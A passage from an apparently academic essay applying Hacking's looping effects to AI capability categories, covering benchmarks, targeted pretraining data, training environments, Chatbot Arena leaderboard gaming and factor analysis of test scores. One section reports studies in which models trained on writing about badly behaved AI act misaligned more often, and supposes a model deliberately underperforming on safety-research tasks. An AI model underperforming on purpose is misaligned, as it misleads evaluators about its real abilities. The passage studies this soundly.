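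Hacking had noticed the case of dog breeding, and said that any feedback in it works over many generations and not on individuals. Khalidi replies that it works on both, because people also train each dog, and that the changes from breeding are more lasting anyway. If looping is defined to require awareness, then only people, and perhaps some animals, are subject to it, but only because of the definition. The philosopher Rachel Cooper, whom Tsou quotes, makes a similar point. She says that ideas affect only human kinds, just as antibiotics affect only bacteria, and that nobody has shown that being affected by ideas is more important.

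Allen (2018), in *Kinds behaving badly*, accepts that looping effects can occur even when the members of a kind don't know how they are classified. For example, a diagnosis of autism may change how teachers treat a child who does not speak, and so change the child, even if the child does not understand the diagnosis. But Allen argues that members who do know how others classify them can act in ways that nothing else can.

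The argument starts from Hacking's claim that people can act intentionally only under some description. Someone typing a paper is writing it on purpose but probably not polishing the keys on purpose, though the same movements do both. If a new diagnosis supplies new descriptions, it makes new intentional actions possible. Cooper objected with the example of Ug, a caveman banging two flints together before language was invented. Ug has a definite intention, either to make music or to make fire, although he has no words for either. Allen replies that Ug must still be able to tell music from fire. That is classification without language, so the example does not show that anyone can act intentionally without classifying.

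The flints would make the same noise if Ug banged them together without thinking, so it is unclear what the intention changes outside Ug's head. Allen answers with cases of mistakes and faking. For example, someone with autism who doesn't mind changes to their routine might come to believe the stereotype that people with autism dislike them, and keep to a strict routine to avoid distress that a change would never have caused. This person will not behave quite like someone who needs the routine, or like someone who neither needs it nor thinks they do. By contrast, a 4 kg table goes on behaving like a 4 kg table even if someone believes it weighs 5 kg.

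As for faking, many girls with autism hide their symptoms at school. They do it imperfectly, and it leaves them exhausted and anxious, so their behaviour again differs from that of both people without autism and autistic people who aren't hiding anything. In this case the loop was completed, because the most recent edition of the American diagnostic manual mentions that patients may mask their symptoms.

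I expect most readers to find both sides partly right. Both can be, because Khalidi and Allen answer different questions. Khalidi shows that a category can change its members and force people to revise it even if the members know nothing. Allen shows that members who know something are harder to study, since their behaviour may reflect what they believe about themselves or want others to believe about them. Allen leaves open which non-humans should be grouped with humans in this respect. The test is whether they can deceive, or be mistaken about their own properties and act on the mistake. It is not enough that people describe them in those terms, as they sometimes do with a malfunctioning computer network.

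### When feedback is not a loop

Tsou agrees with Khalidi that looping can occur in categories whose members aren't people, but thinks Hacking was too quick to see loops in the human sciences. In Tsou's reconstruction, Hacking begins with two true claims: people react to how others classify them, and classifications in the human sciences therefore change the people they describe. Hacking then claims that experts must revise the classifications to keep up, and concludes that the things classified are unstable. Tsou accepts that classifications change people, and calls this classificatory feedback, but denies that experts must then revise the classifications.

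A positive HIV test, for example, changes a person's life and may bring stress and stigma, but these effects give doctors no reason to revise what they mean by HIV or how they test for it. They can also still predict that antiretroviral drugs will help. A true looping effect requires the classification to change a significant number of its members in much the same way, and in a way that the old classification cannot accommodate. Tsou thinks that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality but that it is far less common than Hacking suggested.

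Depression may be an in-between case. A large international study found that sadness, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness were part of a common core of symptoms in every country studied. But patients in China more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, while patients in the West more typically complain of guilt. Tsou suggests that looping may have produced such local subtypes without changing the core.

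Tsou attributes to Hacking a claim about all human classifications, but acknowledges that Hacking's earlier work was more qualified. The 2006 lecture also repeats Hacking's old warning that no two cases of making up people are likely to be the same. Tsou's objection therefore weakens the slogan about moving targets more than it weakens the individual histories. Still, the distinction is useful, and it applies outside psychiatry. When governments made marijuana illegal, growers hid their plants and bred much stronger strains, which botanists have had to work out how to classify. Tsou counts this as a loop in a natural science, though it may be a modest one, since most botanists still recognise a single species.

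*The Ontology of Interactive Kinds* (Hauswald, 2016) distinguishes three main types of looping effect by what they change. In individual-looping, a diagnosis might transform one patient's life but leave the disorder as it was. In category-looping, psychiatrists might widen a definition although no patient has changed. In kind-looping, the properties that occur together in patients change, as when patients came to have seventeen personalities instead of two. Hauswald counts a kind as interactive only if it is subject to kind-looping, and sees such a kind as a cluster of causally related properties that changes over time. This is close to Boyd's account, except that the classification is now one of the causes acting on the cluster.

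Statistics alone often can't show which of these has happened. The first attempt to count autistic children, in London, found 4.5 per 10,000, and some later counts found as many as 40. In 2006, researchers were still arguing about whether autism had become more common or whether doctors had widened the definition and become more alert to it. Nobody had the same argument about obesity, which really had increased. If evaluators reported that twice as many models could reason as a year before, they would have to rule out a wider definition of reasoning or greater alertness to it as the cause.

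Vesterinen (2021), in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect*, distinguishes changes in a kind from reactions to the status of its label. Hacking wrote that after hearing voices became central to the diagnosis of schizophrenia, patients stopped reporting it, and psychiatrists came to give it less weight. That is a reaction to the label, and the patients may have gone on hearing voices. Hacking also thought that what the voices said changed, which would be a change in the condition itself. Someone who looked only at the number of reports could not tell a change in the condition from a change in what patients were willing to report.

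### Developers who respond to a category

A loop can run without awareness, so language models could be part of one even if they have none. Developers could mediate the loop. Suppose evaluators begin to use "reasoning" for deduction, induction and planning, and publish scores under that heading. Developers who want a higher score train their next model on all three. Partly because of the category, the new model has a different mixture of abilities from the old one, and evaluators have to revise what they count as reasoning or what they believe about it.

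Hacking's five elements are all present in AI, but people fill the roles differently than in psychiatry. In psychiatry, the experts classify and the patients respond. A psychiatrist who expects a patient to have seventeen personalities has to wait for the patient to produce them. In AI, the developers are among the experts, and they also produce the response, because they can retrain the model until it does what they had in mind. Like the dogs, the models contribute little to the response themselves.

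As with dogs, most of the change happens between generations. Ranking a released model with fixed weights low on planning does not make it better at planning, but its successor may improve as a result. Khalidi observed that loops involving awareness tend to be faster, since people can react within a lifetime while a breeder has to wait for many litters. Developers wait far less time than breeders, so this difference may not be important for AI.

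Fellows describes how people on social media were already comparing Apple's voice assistant Siri to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, on the day Siri launched, 4 October 2011. The researcher Andrea Guzman argues that Apple had foreseen this problem and designed Siri to signal submission by giving it a female voice and the role of an assistant. If so, a fictional category of dangerous machines influenced a real machine through its designers, even if Siri itself had no information about Skynet. However, the example concerns Siri's manner and does not show that the category made Siri better or worse at anything.

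Such a loop could make a capability category either more useful or less useful. *The looping effects of psychological theories*, which extends Hacking's idea from classifications to theories, distinguishes effects that strengthen what a theory describes from effects that weaken it, and intended effects from unintended ones. A developer who trains a model on a wide range of reasoning problems might make reasoning skills more closely correlated, so that skill at deduction becomes a better guide to skill at planning. If the developer drills the model on one narrow type of logic puzzle because the test contains it, the score will rise but may become a worse guide to the model's other abilities. Khalidi would call the first outcome self-fulfilling and the second self-defeating, and the same company could easily produce both in the same year.

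There may also be limits to what developers can do. Khalidi gives the example of roentgenium, element 111, which physicists made by fusing bismuth and nickel. It exists because people thought of it and decided to make it, but they could not have made just any nucleus, since one with 120 protons and 10 neutrons would not hold together. Likewise, a developer might find it easy to produce a model that is good at planning and bad at translation, but impossible to produce one that is good at planning and bad at deduction. That failure would suggest that something other than the developer's choices connects planning with deduction.

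Tsou's standard is met only if developers train for a category, models change, and the category then needs revising. Replacing an easy test with a harder one does not revise the category, just as setting a harder exam does not change what algebra is. Evaluators would revise the category if they stopped counting a certain type of puzzle as reasoning because models had learned to solve it with a trick useful for nothing else. The term "reasoning model" may need a different kind of revision if developers all copy the first models that wrote out their steps and the term stops distinguishing one model from another.

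Vesterinen concludes that in psychiatry, knowing how the feedback works can help investigators explain why a kind varies and say where their generalisations will stop holding. Similarly, someone who knows that a developer trained a model heavily on short programs in one language has some idea of where its coding score will be a good guide and where it will not.

### Are the models themselves indifferent?

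So far the models have been passive, and Fellows argues that they can only be passive. On this view, AI tools belong to indifferent kinds, but programmers have designed them to look like members of interactive kinds. The classic example is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote between 1964 and 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. The program picked out keywords and turned them into prompts, so a remark about one's father might lead to "Tell me about your father". Some users refused to believe it was only a program, even after Weizenbaum explained how it worked.

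Fellows thinks that the looping in such cases happens on the human side. People talk to a machine as if it were thinking, and gradually change what they mean by "thinking" until it fits the machine. Alan Turing predicted such a change in usage in 1950. In Hauswald's terms, this looks like category-looping without kind-looping, because only the word changes. Something similar could happen to "reasoning" if people got used to applying it to whatever chatbots do. Fellows wrote in 2023 that there was no evidence that machines fundamentally change their behaviour because of how they conceive of people's classifications, or that they had ever resisted one.

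Someone could have written a thousand articles about ELIZA without altering a line of its script. Language models differ in that developers train them on text that includes a lot of writing about language models. If many documents describe AI assistants as behaving in a certain way, a model that learns to predict those documents learns to associate the behaviour with AI assistants. When the developer then sets the model up to answer as an AI assistant, that association may influence what it does. People write about the results, and some of that writing ends up in the training text of later models. Patients who had seen the film about Eve were in a roughly comparable position.

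In 2023, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested the central step in *Taken out of context*. They trained language models on written descriptions of imaginary chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answered in German. When the researchers later prompted a model to respond as Pangolin, it could answer an English question in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, so the model wasn't just copying answers it had seen. This worked only if the training text included many rewordings of each description, and it worked better in larger models. But the model must have been able to write German already, so the description only affected which of its existing abilities it used.

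Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on descriptions of AI in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text with varying amounts of writing about AI that behaves well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave badly more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their score for misaligned behaviour (acting against what people want from them) from 45% to 9%. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

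This is good evidence that models can come to resemble what people write about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that classification makes no difference to them. But the evidence is about character, since the score reflects what a model chooses to do and could fall from 45% to 9% without any change in its programming ability. The experiment also didn't include a complete loop, because the researchers decided what the documents would contain and nobody had to revise a category afterwards.

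A task's description could also affect how much of its ability a model shows. Suppose an evaluator gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. The model completes 30% of the tasks described as safety research and 40% of the others.

Someone who had only the lower figure would underestimate how well this model can code. Another model that completed 35% of the tasks under both descriptions would beat it in one comparison and lose to it in the other. Because the tasks are matched, the gap between this model's two figures is very unlikely to reflect a difference in ability. As with the patients who stopped reporting voices, the measurement would have changed, but what it was supposed to measure probably would not have.

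It would also resemble Allen's cases of faking if the model behaved differently both from a model that couldn't do the work and from one that could and was trying. Whether this was deception in the full sense would depend on whether the model had intentions, which can't be determined from scores. Either way, evaluators could no longer assume that a low score means a lack of ability.

Even a result like this would not show a model responding to a capability category, because the labels describe the task rather than the model, and nobody has told the model that it is good or bad at coding. The gap might also come from rewards in later training rather than from training text about AI.

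Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, goes further than any of these experiments and argues that language models take part in loops directly, as both classifier and classified. Beyer is mainly interested in social categories such as AI companions and virtual therapists. He relies on what models observably do, including their ability to talk about how people are using words, and deliberately avoids the question of whether they are conscious. Fellows requires that members of an interactive kind know and care about their labels. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because a model could change its behaviour in response to text about AI, as Beyer's standard requires, without caring what it is called.

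Beyer's standard is more useful for capability categories, because a prediction about a model fails just as badly whether or not the model cares. The two experiments found that descriptions can affect which abilities a model uses and how it behaves, but neither found that describing AI as bad at something makes a model unable to do it.

Researchers could test this fairly directly by training two models on the same text, but giving one of them thousands of additional documents saying that AI models are hopeless at a particular skill, such as geometry. If that model then did worse at geometry, they could give both models a little practice or a strong instruction to keep trying. If the gap closed at once, that would suggest that the documents had only discouraged the model from using a skill it had. That explanation would be less likely if the gap remained.

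Discouragement could turn into a real lack of ability. For example, if documents describing AI as bad at geometry led a model to give up early on geometry problems, it would have fewer successes to learn from during reinforcement learning, and training would improve its geometry less. The documents would then have helped make their description true, much as a pupil who believes they are bad at mathematics may stop practising and become bad at it.

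## How does a category get into a model's training?

Writing about AI can influence a model without anyone intending it to, but developers also train toward capability categories deliberately. This can start a cycle. Someone names a category, and people begin to treat a benchmark as the measure of it. Developers then aim for a higher score and change how they train, which changes their models. After that, someone may have to revise the benchmark or the category itself. The evidence for these steps comes mostly from separate cases, so it supports the individual steps better than it supports the claim that any one category has gone through the whole cycle.

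### From a name to a goal

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarks to a funder's need to measure progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers kept making promises on this scale and falling far short, and DARPA, the US defence agency that paid for much of the work, had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it began to set narrower problems. Researchers built a solution with the data they were given, and the agency tested it on data they had not seen.

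In the MNIST benchmark, for example, a model has to identify the handwritten digit in a small image. The best models are now right about 99.87% of the time. If the test images played no part in building the model, are a random sample from their source, and are numerous enough, the score is a good estimate of how the model will do on new images from that source. Anyone who concludes from the score that the model can read handwriting is assuming that the skill carries over to other handwriting, such as shopping lists, and that the benchmark represents what people mean by reading handwriting. Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state such assumptions and look for evidence for and against them.

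Often people rely on the benchmark's name instead. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, gave the example of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The name suggests gross domestic product, but the tasks are self-contained. The model gets the documents it needs and usually produces another document. Burnham thinks a high score is good evidence that a model can do tasks like these, but that it was foolish to expect it to mean that whole jobs would be automated.

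A benchmark score becomes a goal because people get credit for raising it. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that record scores bring conference papers, citations and media attention, so developers design and train their models to fit the benchmarks.

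### Choosing what a model reads

Developers start pretraining with far more web text than they want to use. Some divide it into groups, by topic or website for instance, and adjust how much of each group they include until trial models score well on benchmarks. Others score each document separately with a classifier, a small program trained to tell good text from bad. DCLM-Baseline, one leading method, takes its examples of good text from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from a set of instructions and answers for AI assistants. These examples were chosen by trying various options and comparing the benchmark results. Under this method, a document counts as high quality largely because models trained on similar documents did well on the benchmarks.

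In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple openly selected pretraining data to match benchmarks, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. First, a program converted about 10 million web documents and thousands of benchmark questions into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. For each question, the researchers then ranked the documents from most to least similar, and they scored each document by its best rank for any question. Finally, they trained a fast classifier to recognise the top-scoring 10% of documents and used it to rank the whole collection of trillions of words. By default, they kept the highest-ranked tenth of the text.

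To rank in the top tenth of the 10 million documents, a document had to be among roughly the 200 closest to at least one of more than 14,000 questions. Even these documents resembled the questions only moderately. A page on how leaves make sugar might qualify because of a single question about photosynthesis. When the researchers instead ranked documents by their average similarity to all the questions, their models scored about 58% on the benchmarks rather than 62%.

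The researchers compared methods by training more than 500 models, the largest with about a thousand times the computing power of the smallest. They targeted ten standard benchmarks and tested on the same ten. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection needed 2.1 times as much computing power to match those trained on the targeted text, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. In each of the two web collections, targeting beat all the other methods on 9 of the 10 benchmarks.

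Leaked answers explain very little of this. The researchers targeted only the benchmarks' practice questions, and in one of the two collections they removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. Leaving those documents in raised the average score by only 0.2 points, and targeting the test questions themselves raised it by 0.1.

They also targeted one benchmark at a time. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and WinoGrande contains sentences in which the model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

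| Benchmark aimed at | ARC-Easy | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 66.4 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 |
| WinoGrande | 69.2 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 |

Each model did best on the benchmark its text was chosen for, but gains on the other benchmarks were uneven. Choosing text for ARC-Easy also produced a fairly good MMLU score, whereas choosing it for WinoGrande left MMLU close to the 25% expected from guessing. ARC-Easy and MMLU therefore have something in common, though it might be the multiple-choice format as much as the science. Choosing text for WinoGrande improved LAMBADA scores as much as choosing it for LAMBADA itself. Format is a less likely explanation for that result, since LAMBADA requires the model to supply the last word of a passage.

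The first and third rows matter most for whether categories are natural. ARC-Easy and TriviaQA could both be called tests of knowledge, and more computing power would normally raise both scores. But the model aimed at ARC-Easy scores 4.5 points higher on science than the model aimed at TriviaQA, and 23.1 points lower on trivia. Across these two models alone, skill at one goes with weakness at the other. Which abilities occur together in a group of models therefore depends partly on what their developers were aiming at.

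Aiming at all ten benchmarks avoided most of these trade-offs within the ten, but it lowered scores on other benchmarks. In a larger training run, with 7-billion-weight models, the targeted model averaged 66.5% on the ten, against 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, it averaged 44.2%, against 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline.

A model trained on text chosen only for the 39 other benchmarks did better on the original ten than this pattern would suggest. It scored 65.0%, slightly more than DCLM-Baseline. The variety of benchmarks seems to have been the reason, since targeting up to five of the 39 brought no steady improvement on the original ten, but adding more after that reliably helped.

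These models are small by current standards. The larger ones did better when the researchers kept more of the text, so choosing documents this way may narrow a large model less. Developers can also aim at a category in the training stages after pretraining.

### Buying practice

Reinforcement learning requires tasks, a way of grading the results, and a setting with tools where the model can attempt the tasks, which developers call an environment. Barber and Denain describe environments that imitate Airbnb, Excel and a financial data terminal in an early 2026 piece for Epoch AI's newsletter that drew on 18 people in the industry. In a typical coding environment, the model gets a software project with a known bug and succeeds if the project's tests pass afterwards. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified works in much the same way.

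A category can therefore move from testing into training with little change. Companies sell environments for both, although an employee of one estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Prime Intellect pays bounties for new environments, including some that copy prominent benchmarks. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in July 2026 to build environments that both train and test AI agents, and that its backers include insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

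Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Copying existing websites takes a lot of routine programming, so developers outsource much of it, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis.

Mathematics and coding entered training first because programs can grade them. Training on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is now growing quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable. A category with checkable answers can therefore enter training well before one like creativity, even if users care about both.

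Developers also choose tasks according to what the current model can do. The usual training algorithms compare successful attempts with failed ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Training therefore keeps shifting to tasks the model can't yet do reliably. One researcher also wanted the tasks to resemble each other and draw on common skills. If developers choose tasks that way, the abilities in a category may improve together partly because the chosen tasks share skills.

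Vendors often sell the same training environment to several developers, since an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much. Rival companies' models may have similar strengths because they were trained in the same environments. If deduction and planning improve together in models from five companies, that is weaker evidence of a cause independent of the category than if the companies had used different environments.

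Burnham pointed out that a model might improve even on a secret benchmark because its developer happened to buy a training environment much like it. So a coding benchmark that no developer has seen may still contain little that is new to the models.

### Choosing among models

A developer can also raise a score by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to assign each model a strength, π, and ranks the models by strength. Model A is expected to beat model B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B), so a model of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four.

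*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Companies could publish their preferred version's score and withhold the others.

Some of the benefit is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of ten identical entries would score roughly 15 points too high on average. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a 17-point difference is ordinary statistical noise. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

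New votes correct for luck but not for real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps companies identify their best models, and it is if the voters want what the company's customers want. But over several generations, a company that always keeps the version voters prefer will get models that suit the voters. The software developer Simon Willison also objected that the policy rewards companies for entering dozens of versions and hides how the others did.

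A company can go further and report each benchmark score from a different version of its model. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" in this way, as The Decoder reported. Nobody could download a model with that combination of scores. The reported numbers changed without a corresponding change in any model.

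Entering the Arena also gives companies access to voters' questions, which they can train on. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much training on Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge, the copies beat a fixed opponent 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

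LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much in the Arena. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also concluded that the gains were specific to the Arena, but the MMLU scores are not enough to show this, because practice at answering people's questions could make a model better at conversation without raising its score on a multiple-choice exam.

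### Four reasons for a higher score

Interpreting such a result requires knowing why the score went up. Suppose a new model gets 70% on a coding benchmark where its predecessor got 50%. The new model may have memorised some of the questions, practised the format (such as the layout of the problems or the way the test checks an answer), or become better at coding in general. Or evaluators may have changed what they count as coding.

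Fodor gives a possible case of memorisation. On physics questions from the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 scored 65% on the publicly available set and 26% on a newly generated one. If the two sets were equally difficult, much of the higher score came from GPT-4 having seen the questions in training.

A model can learn the format of a test without learning any of its answers, so new questions alone do not rule out practice at the format. Fodor cites an estimate that familiarity with the type of task raised GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 percentage points relative to newer benchmarks. Coaching similarly raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test, but those scores then predict their performance on other tasks less well.

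A model that has really become better at coding should also do better when the same kind of problem is presented in a different format, such as a vague complaint from a customer. Burnham says that coding agents have become useful for many tasks that don't obviously resemble the benchmarks. This could be real improvement, but companies may be training on many more tasks than outsiders know about, in which case some of the tasks Burnham refers to were not new to the models.

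Redefining a category can raise a model's score without any model changing. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Chatbot Arena questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian would have tended to climb the ranking even if its weights had stayed the same, because Russian counted for more of the ranking. Evaluators can detect this by giving the new test to an old model. If the old model's score has also gone up, the test has changed.

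One round of training can easily have several of these effects at once. Of the 20 extra points in the coding example, 5 might disappear on new questions and another 8 when the format changes, leaving 7 points of real improvement. A developer's announcement would normally report only the 20-point gain.

### Goodhart's law and looping

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Fodor, Singh and colleagues, and the Apple researchers all apply Goodhart's law to benchmarks. The law accurately describes what happens when models memorise answers or practise a benchmark's format. Evaluators still want to know the same thing, such as how well a model can code, but the score becomes a worse guide to it.

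In a looping effect, the thing that evaluators want to measure changes too. Real improvement in the models is not enough to complete the loop, because the old category might still fit them. Redefining the category is not enough either, because the models might not have changed.

In the Apple experiment, the ten benchmarks became a worse guide to performance on the other 39 when researchers aimed at them, which is a clear case of Goodhart's law. The models also changed, and their abilities occurred together in a different pattern, which is half of a loop. Completing the loop would require developers to train this way on a large scale and evaluators to change their idea of what those ten benchmarks had been measuring.

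So far, evaluators have revised benchmarks much more readily than categories. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple formula for why benchmarks wear out. A question's power to distinguish between leading models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, since a question that all models pass or all models fail does not separate them. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become through leaks or training aimed at the test. A question of exactly the right difficulty with a z of 0.4 keeps 60% of its power to separate models.

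Real improvement raises c, while memorisation and practice at the format raise z. Either can make a benchmark useless, so developers outgrowing a benchmark doesn't show which has happened. In both cases the usual response is to write harder or fresher questions and keep the category's name.

LMArena responded to the dispute by changing its rules. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It also publicly logs every change to its methods, under a policy updated that September (LMArena, 2025). These rules make the ranking harder to exploit, but they do not change what it means for one chatbot to be better than another.

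A case Burnham recalls comes closer to a revision of a category. A high score on Winograd schemas, the ambiguous-pronoun puzzles on which WinoGrande is modelled, once appeared on a list of five signs that artificial general intelligence had arrived. When language models went on to solve nearly all of them, few people concluded that it had arrived, and people instead revised their view of what the puzzles required. It is unclear how much training toward the puzzles contributed to this, because general progress with language could have produced the same result.

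Law schools are a more complete example. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools by reputation, selectivity, job placement and faculty resources. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school administrators, admissions staff and prospective students about the rankings' effects. Schools moved money toward what the formula rewarded, for example by offering scholarships to applicants with high test scores. Some also steered applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula at first left out.

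The part-time programmes are an example of Goodhart's law, because a school could look more selective while teaching the same people. The scholarships, by contrast, changed who studied at a school and what it spent its money on, so the school really became more like what the ranking rewarded. Reputation could also be self-reinforcing, because the magazine measures it by surveying administrators and practitioners, and those who know little about a school may judge it by its previous rank.

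The magazine then revised the measure to count part-time students. An interview in Good Authority about the research describes other changes meant to discourage gaming, although the formula's general structure stayed the same for 20 years. This is a loop, though a modest one by Tsou's standard, since people kept the category of a good law school and corrected its details.

Deans mostly hated the ranking, and unlike developers, who can retrain a model, they had to persuade staff and applicants to go along with their response to it. But in both cases, efforts to raise a score lead to losses that the score doesn't show. A law school that spends more on applicants with high test scores has less for applicants who need the money, and the Apple researchers' model gained on ten benchmarks but lost on 39 others.

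## Do test scores group by the named categories?

If reasoning is a cluster in Boyd's sense, two reasoning tests should largely agree about which models are better, and should agree less with a test of something else, such as translation. The weaker agreement matters just as much because, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, if a mathematics benchmark agrees with a geography quiz as closely as with another mathematics benchmark, it gives no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when neither helps to predict the other.

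Since 2023, researchers have looked for groups in several large tables of test scores. They have found some, but most do not match the named categories.

### How factor analysis works

With three tests, it is enough to look at the three correlations. With 44 tests there are 946 pairs, so researchers use factor analysis to look for a few factors behind them, as psychologists did with people's scores. The basic equation is

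x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is the model's level on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that test. L is a table of loadings, which describe how strongly each test depends on each factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in that test's scores across models that the factor accounts for, so a factor with a loading of 0.9 accounts for 81%.

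In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide in advance which tests belong together and check whether the scores fit. In an exploratory analysis, any test can load on any factor. Researchers choose how many factors to keep by rules of thumb, such as dropping those no larger than random numbers would produce. The factors come out numbered, and researchers name each one by reading through the tests with the highest loadings and thinking of a word that covers most of them.

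The factors are not unique either. If models differ in verbal and mathematical skill, one could describe them just as accurately by their overall level and how far they lean towards mathematics. One can calculate either pair of numbers from the other, and both pairs reproduce the correlations exactly. Researchers usually pick the version in which each test depends mainly on one factor, because it is easiest to interpret. So even a perfect fit would not prove that models contain the abilities the factors are named after.

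### Do the factors match their names?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first analysis of this kind, and it used 27 tasks and 29 models from the time of GPT-3. The first author, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to need. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning.

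The language-modelling factor consists of the four tasks labelled language modelling. The reasoning factor is more mixed. Mathematics and pattern-finding problems load on it heavily, but so do TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and a test of recognising toxic comments. In a second analysis, which used a method better suited to small samples, both deduction tests came under comprehension, and questions from the American law school admission test did not fit any factor. These groupings differ from what most people mean by reasoning, which includes deduction but not recognising toxic comments.

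Some individual correlations are just as odd. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, correlated at 0.96 with the harder benchmark MATH, as the cluster account predicts. But it correlated at 0.97 with a test of social bias, at 0.89 with the toxic-comment test, and at only 0.45 with the law school questions. Burnell and colleagues do report that correlations were generally strongest between tasks with the same label. They also call the interpretation of factors "inherently somewhat subjective".

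The reasoning factor may depend heavily on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Tests on which these two did well would tend to be grouped together, whatever the reason. They were also the largest models in the set trained both to follow instructions and to give answers that people liked, so the factor could reflect OpenAI's training methods as easily as an ability to reason. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, which is not surprising with 29 AI models.

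*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, named each factor from summaries of the tasks that loaded most heavily on it. One factor is called graduate-level reasoning, but reasoning tasks also load on several others. The maths test MATH shares a factor with a summarisation test, and GSM8K, another maths test, loads most heavily on a factor that otherwise contains mainly medical, legal and scientific questions. Even two tests of whether one sentence follows from another load on different factors.

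Maimon and colleagues suggest that mathematics and summarising group together because both require exactness. They may be right, but a language model could generate a plausible name for almost any group of tests, so the names are weak evidence of what the tests have in common.

The groups are better supported than the names given to them. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, they found all eight factors again, nearly unchanged. They could also run a new test on 12 models and use the factors to predict the scores of the other 48. For types of task already well represented in the data, the predictions correlated with the real scores at more than 0.85. This is a useful kind of projectibility, although a model's general strength would predict a good deal on its own. The number of groups is less certain. When the researchers limited the analysis to six or seven factors, some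 merged and others disappeared, and they do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

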